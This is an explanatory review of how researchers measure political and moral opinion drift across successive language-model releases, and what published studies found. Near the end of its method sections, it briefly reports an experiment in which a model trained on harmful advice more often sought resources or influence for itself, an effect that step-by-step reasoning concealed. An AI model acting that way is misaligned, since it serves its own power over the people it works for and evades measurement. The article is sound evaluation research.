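# Measuring whether language models' opinions change from release to release

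## What does it mean for a model's opinions to trend across releases?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to text. If someone asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, the model will often give an answer that leans one way. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model may lean differently from the old one. Researchers therefore ask successive models the same questions and check whether the answers move in a consistent direction, most often to the political left or right. "Opinion" here means only the position that an answer takes, and the measurements do not depend on whether the model has beliefs.

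### Why follow the answers over time?

One reason is that chatbots can influence people's political opinions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39 percent of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Metaxa and Engler attribute most of the persuasion in those results to a high density of factual claims. The direction of a model's lean seems to matter too. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that Fisher and colleagues found that partisan models moved users' policy opinions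 and budget choices toward the model's side, even against the users' own party. Those models were plainly partisan, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small shift between two releases would affect users.

Measuring trends also helps hold developers accountable. OpenAI states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, aims for even-handedness. A July 2025 US executive order sought to keep "woke" AI out of government, though Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's GPT-5 models score about 30 percent lower for bias than the models before them. Outsiders can check that claim only by measuring successive releases themselves.

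Because of these concerns, Metaxa and Engler argue for longitudinal monitoring, with systems that put the same questions to models daily or weekly and keep every answer. They base their argument on four attributes of deployed models, which they abbreviate as DEEP. The models are *dynamic*, because answers vary by chance and developers sometimes change a model or its standing instructions without saying so. They are *ephemeral*, because if nobody asked a chatbot a question last month, nobody can find out today what it would have answered then. They are *embedded* in products whose filters and tools alter the output, and *personalised*, since many chatbots now store facts about their users.

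Ephemerality is the best of these arguments, because a missed measurement can't be made later. Embedding and personalisation partly weaken the case for monitoring, because a monitor usually sends its questions through the developer's API (the interface for other programs) with no user history, and so observes a system that differs from the one most people use. Monitoring is also expensive. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests sending each prompt fifteen to twenty-five times for a reliable result, across many topics, models and languages. They want developers to offer cheaper research access, and they want legal protection for auditors.

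### Releases, snapshots and aliases

A *release* is a version of a model that its developer makes available, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 5. A *release line* is the series of releases that one developer makes under one family name. Releases are frequent. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists ten general-purpose text models released between 9 July and 17 November 2026, not counting versions for medicine or security work.

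A researcher who queries a model through the API has to name either a snapshot or an alias. A *snapshot* is a fixed version that the developer commits not to change. An *alias* is a name that the developer can point to a different snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` as a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Researchers can't always tell the two apart by looking for a date, since `claude-sonnet-4-6` has none but is also a snapshot. OpenAI moved the alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot three times between August and November 2026. If a study records only "ChatGPT, October 2026", readers can't be confident which release its result belongs to.

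### From a question to a number

An *item* is one question or statement that researchers put to the model, such as this invented one, "The government should raise the minimum wage." In a common closed format, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses for some of its tests, the model has to choose a point on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers then use a rule to convert the choice into a *stance*, the position expressed as a number. Here, −1 is the far left and +1 is the far right. Agreement with a higher minimum wage counts as left, so "strongly agree" becomes −1, "agree" −0.5, "neither" 0, "disagree" +0.5, and "strongly disagree" +1.

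Models do not give the same answer every time, so the researcher asks again. Each further answer to exactly the same prompt is a *repeat*. Suppose that 14 of 20 answers are "agree" and 6 are "neither". The model's score on this item in this wording is the average, −0.35. Some models used to report the probability of each possible answer directly, which could save researchers part of this work, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not offer those probabilities, according to OpenAI's changelog.

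A *paraphrase*, a rewording meant to keep the meaning, may give a different number, and so may a reversed question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asks models both whether they approve of a course of action and whether they oppose it, then combines the answers to cancel any bias toward "yes". On the wage item, suppose a model answers "yes" to "do you approve?" 80 percent of the time and "no" to "do you oppose?" 60 percent of the time. It then favours the rise with probability 0.8 in the first form and 0.6 in the second. Its stance is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 in favour, or −0.4 on the left–right scale, and its bias toward "yes" is the difference, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

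People rarely ask chatbots to tick a box, so many studies let the model write freely. A second language model, called a *judge*, usually then scores the answers by following written instructions. In response to our wage item, a model might write three paragraphs of arguments on both sides and a closing sentence in favour of a modest rise. One judge might score that answer as −0.5 and another as 0. OpenAI's bias test uses GPT-5 thinking as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage or the model presenting political views as its own. This score doesn't measure whether an answer leans left or right. When it falls from one release to the next, the answers have become less biased by OpenAI's standard, but they may have moved left, right or neither way.

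The *instrument* consists of the items, prompt wording, answer format, settings and scoring. A release's overall score is its average score across all the items.

### Two kinds of series

*Don't Change My View* (2025) points out that existing bias tests were built to compare models, not to track one model over time or detect sudden shifts. Researchers can measure change over time in two ways.

In a calendar series, researchers send the same prompts to the same model name week after week. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics and counts the refusals. In August 2025 it recorded a marked rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text that no announcement explained. Such a series can show closely when a change happened, but not what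 caused it. If the model name is an alias, the developer may have switched it to another snapshot. If the name refers to a single snapshot, results should stay steady apart from noise, and a larger change needs another explanation.

A release series has one measurement per release, plotted in release order. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare the value profiles of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models. The researcher knows that the model has changed between measurements, but the results are hard to interpret because the developer changed a great deal at once (training data, size, safety training, reasoning) and a release line has only a handful of points. Claims that "models are drifting left" nearly always refer to a release series, while showing that "ChatGPT changed last month" requires a calendar series.

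### Difference, step, trend and spread

Two releases can show a difference but not a trend. If one scores −0.10 and the next −0.25, the newer release is further left on this instrument, but we can't predict the following release's score from these two.

A *step change* is a sudden, lasting shift between two measurements. Six releases with scores of −0.10, −0.11, −0.09, −0.30, −0.31 and −0.29 show one between the third and the fourth. A *trend* is a consistent direction over several releases, as in −0.10, −0.14, −0.18, −0.23, −0.27 and −0.31. Fitting a straight line can hide the difference, because the line falls faster for the step series (0.050 per release) than for the trend series (0.043). The two call for different forecasts and different explanations (one decision by the developer for a step change, a pressure that acts on every release for a trend). A shift that does not last is neither.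 For example, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025 that, according to Metaxa and Engler, was gone a week later.

The spread of a model's answers can also change while the mean stays the same. Suppose an older release scores −0.5 on five items and +0.5 on five others, and a newer one scores 0 on all ten. Both average zero, but the newer release no longer gives a one-sided answer to any item. Zhang and colleagues treat a model's values as a distribution for this reason, and report that the answers of later releases cluster more tightly. The centres of the clusters also move, so their results don't show a change in spread alone. The tightening isn't steady either, since dispersion in their table rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.150 for GPT-5.

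### What goes into a measured score

It helps to write a single score as a sum. The version here adapts a model from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*:

> score = release's stance + item effect + wording effect + (release × item) + (release × wording) + repeat noise + judge error

The *release's stance* is what the researcher wants to measure. The *item effect* is how far an item shifts every release's answers in one direction; for example, nearly all models might favour a higher minimum wage, whatever their other opinions. The *wording effect* is the same kind of shift caused by a phrasing. The two terms in brackets are interactions. *Release × item* is the extra amount by which one release departs from its usual stance on one item, and *release × wording* is that release's specific reaction to a phrasing. *Repeat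 noise* is the chance variation between identical requests, which is not negligible even after averaging. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put 180 prompts twice to each of 40 unchanged model set-ups, and the share of answers in the desired category typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. *Judge error* is the difference between the judge's score and the correct one.

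Subtracting the older release's score from the newer one's, with the same items and wordings for both, cancels the item effect and the wording effect. It also cancels any judge error that is the same for both releases. If the judge places every answer 0.10 too far left, true stances of +0.20 and +0.05 are scored as +0.10 and −0.05, but the difference is still −0.15. Kaplan relies on this to argue that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, provided that its blind spots stay the same and the change does not fall entirely inside them.

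An error that differs by release stays in the result. Suppose two releases both have a true stance of +0.20, but the newer one hedges more. If the judge mistakes hedging for a left-wing position, it might score the older release 0.02 too low and the newer one 0.12 too low. The scores would then show a 0.10 move to the left that never took place. Adding more items of the same sort would only make that false result look more precise. There is some evidence that judges do treat models unequally. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, scores from Claude and GPT-5 as judges diverged most for one tested model, Llama 4. OpenAI's test has a related weakness because GPT-5 thinking is both the judge and one of the models compared. If it scores text like its own too leniently, part of the 30 percent improvement is judge error. Messing's statistical model has a single "model"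 term, which can stand for either the judge or the model under test, and Messing notes that it does not capture the interaction between them.

Interactions with wording also remain after the subtraction, and they can be large. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.91, on a scale from −1 to +1, away from "yes" and from the first printed option. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was close to zero. A series that used only the "do you approve?" form could therefore show a jump between those releases that had little to do with their opinions. Averaging over many items and wordings shrinks the interactions, and how much depends on how many of each the study has.

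The sum is an approximation that fails near the ends of a scale. If a release already scores +1, a further shift in that direction would not appear in its score, so even an error common to the releases may not cancel.

### What the series is meant to measure

The "release's stance" in the equation is an average. The cleanest choice is to average over a defined population of items and wordings, such as every issue in the two main US party platforms, in every reasonable phrasing. Messing treats items and phrasings as random draws from such a population, so that a result can extend beyond the ones a study used.

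A study could instead track the answers that users get in practice. On OpenAI's roughly 500 constructed prompts, many of them provocative, the older models scored up to 0.138 for bias. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the company estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask slanted political questions.

These targets can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of economic and cultural items, while nine in ten of users' political questions are about the economy:

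| | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Economic items | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Cultural items | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Average over the test (50% economic, 50% cultural) | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Average over users' questions (90% economic, 10% cultural) | 0.00 | +0.06 |

The release has moved left on the test but right in the answers its users receive. Both figures are correct, but a headline that gives one without naming its target is close to meaningless. A study of persuasion should measure the answers users receive. A regulator who wants to hold several developers to one standard will probably prefer the defined population.

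Some researchers want to measure a third thing, an underlying disposition, which is a stable tendency behind the answers that would also appear under other questions and settings. They can only infer it. Huang takes agreement between many differently built rating questions, each asked in a separate conversation, as evidence of such a disposition. Kaplan's results are a reason for caution. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether it would decline chances to gain resources or influence for itself. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model declined about as often as a version trained only on sound advice. With reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often than that version did, a difference that a series recorded only with reasoning on would have missed.

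## What have studies of successive releases found?

Most of the published comparisons use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire designed for people. Respondents rate 62 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test produces an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). A "rightward shift" on the social axis therefore means a move toward authoritarianism, which not everyone would call a move to the right.

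*Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) sets out the scoring rule, which gives each answer a fixed weight. Eighteen statements count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score and one toward neither. The economic score is the sum of its weights divided by 8, plus 0.38, and the social score is the sum of its weights divided by 19.5, plus 2.41. A respondent whose social weights sum to zero therefore scores +2.41, not 0, so "left of centre" on this test means left of a point that somebody chose. The constants cancel when two releases are compared, so a measured change is easier to defend than a measured position.

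### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the test 100 times on each model. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis. GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73, which is 1.19 and 1.34 points closer to zero but still well inside the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. Both models are now outdated, but later studies of OpenAI's releases still start from GPT-3.5.

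GPT-4 also gave much milder answers than GPT-3.5, with the share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" falling from 31 percent to 3 percent. If a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one, which is a simplification because the real weights differ by statement, the average strength falls from 0.655 (0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.5) to 0.515. Scores would then shrink by about 21 percent even if the model never changed sides on any statement. The two scores that Weber and colleagues measured shrank by 18 and 22 percent. Milder answers alone could therefore account for roughly the whole shift, although this doesn't prove that GPT-4 took the same sides as GPT-3.5.

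*"Turning right"?* by Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) made the rightward shift widely known. According to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025), they gave the same test to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from three accounts, left the randomness setting at its default and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports a statistically significant move to the right on both axes, larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. The models still scored as left-libertarian.

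Liu and colleagues collected thousands of answers from only a few releases. Press accounts disagree about the number of answers. Hedrih reports 3,000 responses per model. Desmarais (2025), in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, writes that the researchers repeated the questions over 3,000 times with each model. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* counts a little over 3,000 responses altogether. The number of snapshots matters more. ZME Science names GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106, and the last four digits of each name are a date in 2023. For GPT-3.5, the shift "over time" is therefore the difference between a June snapshot and a November one. More answers would make the estimate of that difference more precise, but two snapshots are too few to show a trend.

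The proposed explanations for the shifts are less well supported than the shifts themselves. Gizmodo lists different training data, changes to OpenAI's filters for political topics, unplanned side effects of training, and learning from users. Learning from users would fit the larger shift in GPT-3.5, which had more user interactions. But a snapshot doesn't learn from conversations after its release, so users could have contributed only through the data OpenAI used to train the next snapshot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ in many ways besides usage. Hedrih quotes Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the shifts were "not directly linked to changes in training datasets". Outsiders probably couldn't establish that, since OpenAI does not disclose the details of those datasets.

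### Later OpenAI releases

Two years later, Weber's team extended the series with *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 using 4,000 answers. They gave the questionnaires to dated snapshots of the models, using several prompts, and tested how biased each release was and how much the releases differed. The newer releases appeared less left-leaning, although they still produced progressive profiles on personality questionnaires. With four releases of one model line, twice as many as in the first study, this is the best published evidence that OpenAI's models have moved away from the left.

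Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested three of the same four releases and found GPT-5.2 the furthest left. In English, the economic score moved 0.9 points to the right from GPT-3.5 (−2.77) to GPT-4o (−1.86), then 1.8 points to the left with GPT-5.2 (−3.65), so whether a study found a shift to the right or left would depend on which releases it compared. On the social axis, each release was more libertarian than the last, with scores of −4.15, −4.57 and −5.20. In Spanish, GPT-5.2 was also the furthest left economically and the most libertarian, but GPT-4o was to the left of GPT-3.5 on the economic axis.

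*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar finding from Tracking AI, a public website that gives political questions to current models. GPT-5.6, released in 2026, was the furthest left of all the models on the site on both economic and social issues, while GPT-4o was one of the most moderate. The post also notes that models from the same developer don't get consistent scores, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a trend from them.

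Most of these results would be consistent if OpenAI's models had moved toward the centre up to GPT-4o and away from it afterwards. Aksoy and colleagues' finding is compatible with part of this pattern, because GPT-5.2 could be further left than GPT-4o and still less far left than GPT-3.5. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues found GPT-5.2 further left than GPT-3.5 as well, so the two studies disagree on how the newest release in both compares with the oldest.

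### Comparisons across developers

The researcher Rozado tested models from many developers, then tested newer ones more than a year later. The leading models in the second round still came out left of centre on four political orientation tests, though Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was closer to the centre on average. This finding doesn't show whether a developer's models changed between the rounds, because they could have moved a point or two in either direction and been left of centre both times.

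Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* examined whether chatbots had become more conservative as politics in Washington shifted. The researchers used Rozado's 2024 results as their baseline and copied Rozado's prompts word for word. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, plus two chatbots from conservative companies, on the Political Compass Test and on a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types. They opened a new chat for every question, collected three answers and kept the most common one. If a chatbot refused, they told it to choose one of the options, up to five times.

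Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The others, when they answered, still leaned left. This is useful evidence against a large, general move to the right, but the method could easily miss a small one. Suppose a model used to agree with a statement 90 percent of the time, now agrees 60 percent of the time, and otherwise disagrees. The most frequent of three answers would have been "agree" in 97 percent of tests before and would be "agree" in 65 percent now, so the recorded answer would usually stay the same despite a large change in the model's tendencies.

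Grok is a rare case where the developer's stated wishes plausibly explain a change between releases. In July 2025 a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The version released the next day named low birth rates instead. Brookings cites a *New York Times* analysis that compared the May and July versions on the same political questions and found that the answers had moved right on more than half. However, the direction depended on the questionnaire. Grok moved clearly right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal", on the left of its scale.

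The biggest change in Claude was in how often it refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer and added context about the debate. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, and when it did choose an option, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary. Gemini refused consistently on both quizzes. A left–right score cannot represent refusals. If researchers score only the statements the newer model answers, the two releases have in effect taken different tests. If they keep pressing the model until it answers, the score may record little more than an arbitrary pick.

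For *Changing Tunes*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning workshop, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real regulatory changes, instead of using the quizzes. They asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers were mostly neutral, with a small drift to the right that grew over the period. The drift was stronger for some topics and models and often coincided with new releases. The answers also became less certain, with more hedging.

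This is a calendar series, like AI Watchman and the almost daily queries to twelve models in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). If opinions change mostly when a developer releases a new model, the measurements between releases are mainly repeat measurements of the same model. A claim about releases then depends on how many occurred during the 36 weeks, and a chart with 36 points can lead readers to overestimate that number.

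If a left-leaning model hedges more often, its average score can move right even though no answer has changed sides. Suppose a scoring system gives −0.2 to an answer that takes a side and 0 to one that hedges. If the share of hedged answers rises from 50 to 60 percent, the average moves from −0.10 to −0.08. GPT-4's milder answers on the Political Compass Test would have the same effect. One way to tell moderation from a real move to the right is to look at the questions on which the older model leaned right. If the newer model is only more cautious, its answers to those questions should move left.

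A small overall drift can also hide large changes on particular subjects. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary run of the experiment with harmful medical advice. After the training, the share of desirable answers across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but on questions about the model's own resources and influence it fell by about 18 points. That model had received deliberately bad training, so these figures don't carry over to ordinary releases. But averages can hide changes in ordinary releases too, which makes the differences Nogueira and colleagues found between topics more interesting than their overall figure.

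### Moral values

According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*. Fourteen models is a large number for this field, but they are not 14 successive releases in one line. If they came from four developers, for instance, each line would have only three or four. Kaplan criticises this and several other studies of deployed models for not stating how small a change they could detect. Readers need that figure to distinguish a modest moral shift from noise.

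Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of many models with those of a nationally representative sample of people. The study used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The models differed from people and from one another, and the differences were larger for more capable models. Because newer models tend to be more capable, this is indirect evidence that successive releases could be moving away from the public's moral outlook. But developers also release small new models that are weaker than their large old ones, so testing this would require following individual release lines.

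Kirgis's result is compatible with the studies in which newer models moved toward the political centre, because a model could take milder positions on taxes and abortion while the weight it gives to loyalty or authority moves further from the average person's. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, repeated moral dilemmas some weeks later under unchanged model names and found some drift. A difference between two releases on such questions therefore needs to be compared with the difference between repeated tests of the same model. *The Moving Target* follows four open release lines, but it tests them on benchmarks of trustworthiness rather than on opinions.

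### The models of late 2026

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) covers the newest models with detailed political data. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, Gemini Flash 3.6 and Mistral's chatbot to judge 40 actions of recent US presidents. They rated each action's effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population from −5 to +5. Averaged over the five set-ups, Barack Obama's actions scored +2.65, Joe Biden's +2.04, Donald Trump's first-term actions −0.67 and his second-term actions −2.95. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in that order.

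This result may reflect a left-wing lean, but it does not prove one. Vasilyev asked about consequences rather than agreement with a party's views, and there is no agreed set of correct scores to compare with. Claude Opus 5 also helped to choose the 40 actions. The prompt named the president responsible for each action, and Vasilyev did not test whether the names affected the scores.

Vasilyev's study does not compare releases either. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out during the month, but Vasilyev kept using the older models. Vasilyev published all 16,500 judgments and the exact prompts, so anyone could put the same questions to the newer models and use these results as the first point of a series.

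### The results side by side

In the table, "left" and "right" refer to the change and not to the final position.

| Study | Models compared | Questions and answers | Reported change | Releases behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Political Compass, 100 runs each | Right by 1.19 (economic); 1.34 less libertarian | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Political Compass, 3,000 answers or more | Right on both axes, more for GPT-3.5 | A few snapshots |
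| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Political and personality questionnaires, 4,000 answers | Less left-leaning | 4 |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Political Compass, 3 runs in each of 6 roles | In English, left by 0.9 (economic); 1.1 more libertarian | 3 |
| Rozado | Leading models in two rounds | Four political tests in the second round | Still left of centre; Grok-3 nearer the centre | 2 rounds |
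| Brookings | Five mainstream chatbots against Rozado's 2024 results | Two quizzes, 3 answers per question | No clear shift except Grok, to the right | 2 points in time |
| *Changing Tunes* | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 200 questions, weekly for 36 weeks | Small shift to the right, more hedging | Those released within the 36 weeks |
| Naser | Editions of 14 models | Moral values | Values changed between editions | 14 models |

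The studies agree most about where models stand politically. On these tests, most mainstream models score left of centre, regardless of who runs the test or what year the models are from. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play scenarios instead of a quiz, gives a similar picture. On its scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much across the 20 scenarios that the average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. As a partial exception, Nogueira and colleagues got mostly neutral answers from models, using open questions about regulation instead of statements to accept or reject.

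The studies agree much less about direction. A count of studies favours a move to the right, which Weber, Liu, Aksoy and Nogueira and their colleagues all report, but it overstates the evidence because these studies overlap. Aksoy's team includes all of Weber's, and one member of both, Markus Pauly, also co-wrote Nogueira's paper. Weber's and Aksoy's teams both measured the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Liu's team used versions of the same two models. Brookings and Rozado are not independent of each other either, because one supplied the other's baseline.

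Several differences in design could explain the conflict over GPT-5.2, most notably the use of roles. Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged each model's scores over six roles, one neutral and five from Argentine politics, such as a supporter of the libertarian president Javier Milei. A release that plays such roles more convincingly than its predecessor could get a different average even if its neutral answers stayed the same. Aksoy and colleagues examined role-playing separately. The two teams also used different prompts and numbers of repeats, and they may have started from different snapshots of GPT-3.5.

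The studies' scores for nominally the same model on the same test differ by more than the changes they report. Weber and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at −6.59 on the economic axis, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues put it at −2.77. This difference of 3.8 points is about three times the shift that Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which scored −3.65, a shift of 0.9 points to the left of their GPT-3.5 score. Comparing that −3.65 with Weber and colleagues' score for GPT-3.5 would instead show a shift of almost three points to the right.

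## Is a model with the same name still the same model?

The teams may have tested different systems under the same name, which could explain the 3.8-point gap between the two GPT-3.5 scores. A calendar series can have the same problem without anyone noticing if the developer changes the system while the researcher sends identical requests every week.

### What can change behind a name

The developer can move an alias to a new snapshot, sometimes with notice. A 2023 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, quotes documentation in which `gpt-3.5-turbo` pointed to the June 2023 snapshot and would point to the November one from 11 December. A study that used this name throughout December would have mixed two models. Other switches are harder to date. In the thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one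 user asked when `gpt-4o` had moved to a newer snapshot. Another said it had moved about a month after that snapshot's release and that OpenAI had made some other switches quietly. A developer can also update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026.

Even if the model stays the same, the system around it can change, which is what Metaxa and Engler mean by calling models embedded and personalised. The developer may edit the *system prompt* (the chatbot's standing instructions) or adjust its filters, web search or memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that the developer may also make less visible changes, such as storing the model's parameters at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run, or routing sensitive conversations to a different model.

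Reasoning effort is another setting that is easy to overlook. OpenAI's API has seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. If the researcher doesn't choose one, the API uses the developer's default, which may differ between releases. Even a little reasoning can matter. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning hid most of the effect of the training.

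The machine that runs a model may also affect its answers. Kaplan ran the same unmodified open model on two rented server instances at different times. On the later instance, the model declined chances to gain resources or influence 2.8 percentage points less often, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points. The difference fell to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. The server may have affected how often the model took a position, or the difference may be due to chance, since the interval only just excludes zero. A study that reports a 2-point shift between releases should therefore rule out a change of server as the cause.

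### The same model in the API and in the app

Most researchers use the API because it is cheaper and easier to control. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* reports that its team considered testing the consumer chatbots instead, but decided against it. The apps limited the number of questions and personalised their answers, so the team would have needed new accounts every day.

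Kirgis and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT, where people copied the messages by hand. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. Human graders marked harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective ones, such as suggesting professional help, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. The table gives the average number of behaviours per turn, weighted by strength.

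| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, API | 12.70 | 1.95 | −10.75 |
| Harmful, app | 7.40 | 2.26 | −5.14 |
| Protective, API | 0.29 | 5.05 | +4.76 |
| Protective, app | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |

Harmful behaviour fell by a large amount in both the app and the API, but the fall was twice as large in the API. Protective behaviour also rose clearly in the API. In the app, the measured rise was smaller than its standard error of about 1 (the typical size of a chance difference, if the conversations are independent), so it could be due to chance. A researcher who used only the API would have overstated how much better the new release was for ordinary users.

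OpenAI had presented the API versions in this test as close matches for the app. It offered `chatgpt-4o-latest` for testing its latest chat improvements and recommended other models, such as `gpt-4o`, for most uses. So "GPT-4o" could then mean the app or either of two API names. The conversations were about delusions, so these figures don't apply to political questions, but system prompts and filters can affect political answers too.

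In AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues approximate the ChatGPT app by combining two API services, the language model and OpenAI's separate moderation filter. They count a text as refused if either one rejects it. This accounts for one difference between the app and the API, but not for the system prompt or memory.

### One name, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with an earlier test from mid-August, just after GPT-5's launch. Both tests used the same 14 opening messages and the model name `gpt-5-chat-latest`. With GPT-5 as the judge, harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones about ten to one in August, but protective ones were far more common in October.

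GPT-4o gave roughly the same results in both months. A change in the simulated user or the judge would probably have affected GPT-4o's scores too, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the GPT-5 name. Its documentation allowed for this, because `gpt-5-chat-latest` is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ from the tested one a day later. That is fair for anyone who wants to know how ChatGPT behaves today, but too strong for research, because researchers can avoid most of the problem by using a dated snapshot. Kirgis and colleagues did this themselves when they used a dated GPT-5 snapshot as their judge.

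### March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is much older and is the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions both times, but 27 percent of its answers changed. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers ran each snapshot twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, so the change between versions was nearly four times the larger figure. The 27 percent figure does not show whether the answers moved left or right overall. If half of the changed answers had moved left and half right by the same amount, the average stance would not have changed.

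The share of poll questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6 percent in March (about 1,470 questions) to 22.1 percent in June (about 333). As with Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals, this means the two versions' results cover different sets of questions.

The paper became famous for a different result, an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* mentions headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, which Zou considered an oversimplification. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. The model's default guess had changed, and the all-prime test made this look like a loss of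 ability. In their view, a model's capabilities come from its expensive initial training and should stay much the same, while developers regularly alter its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning.

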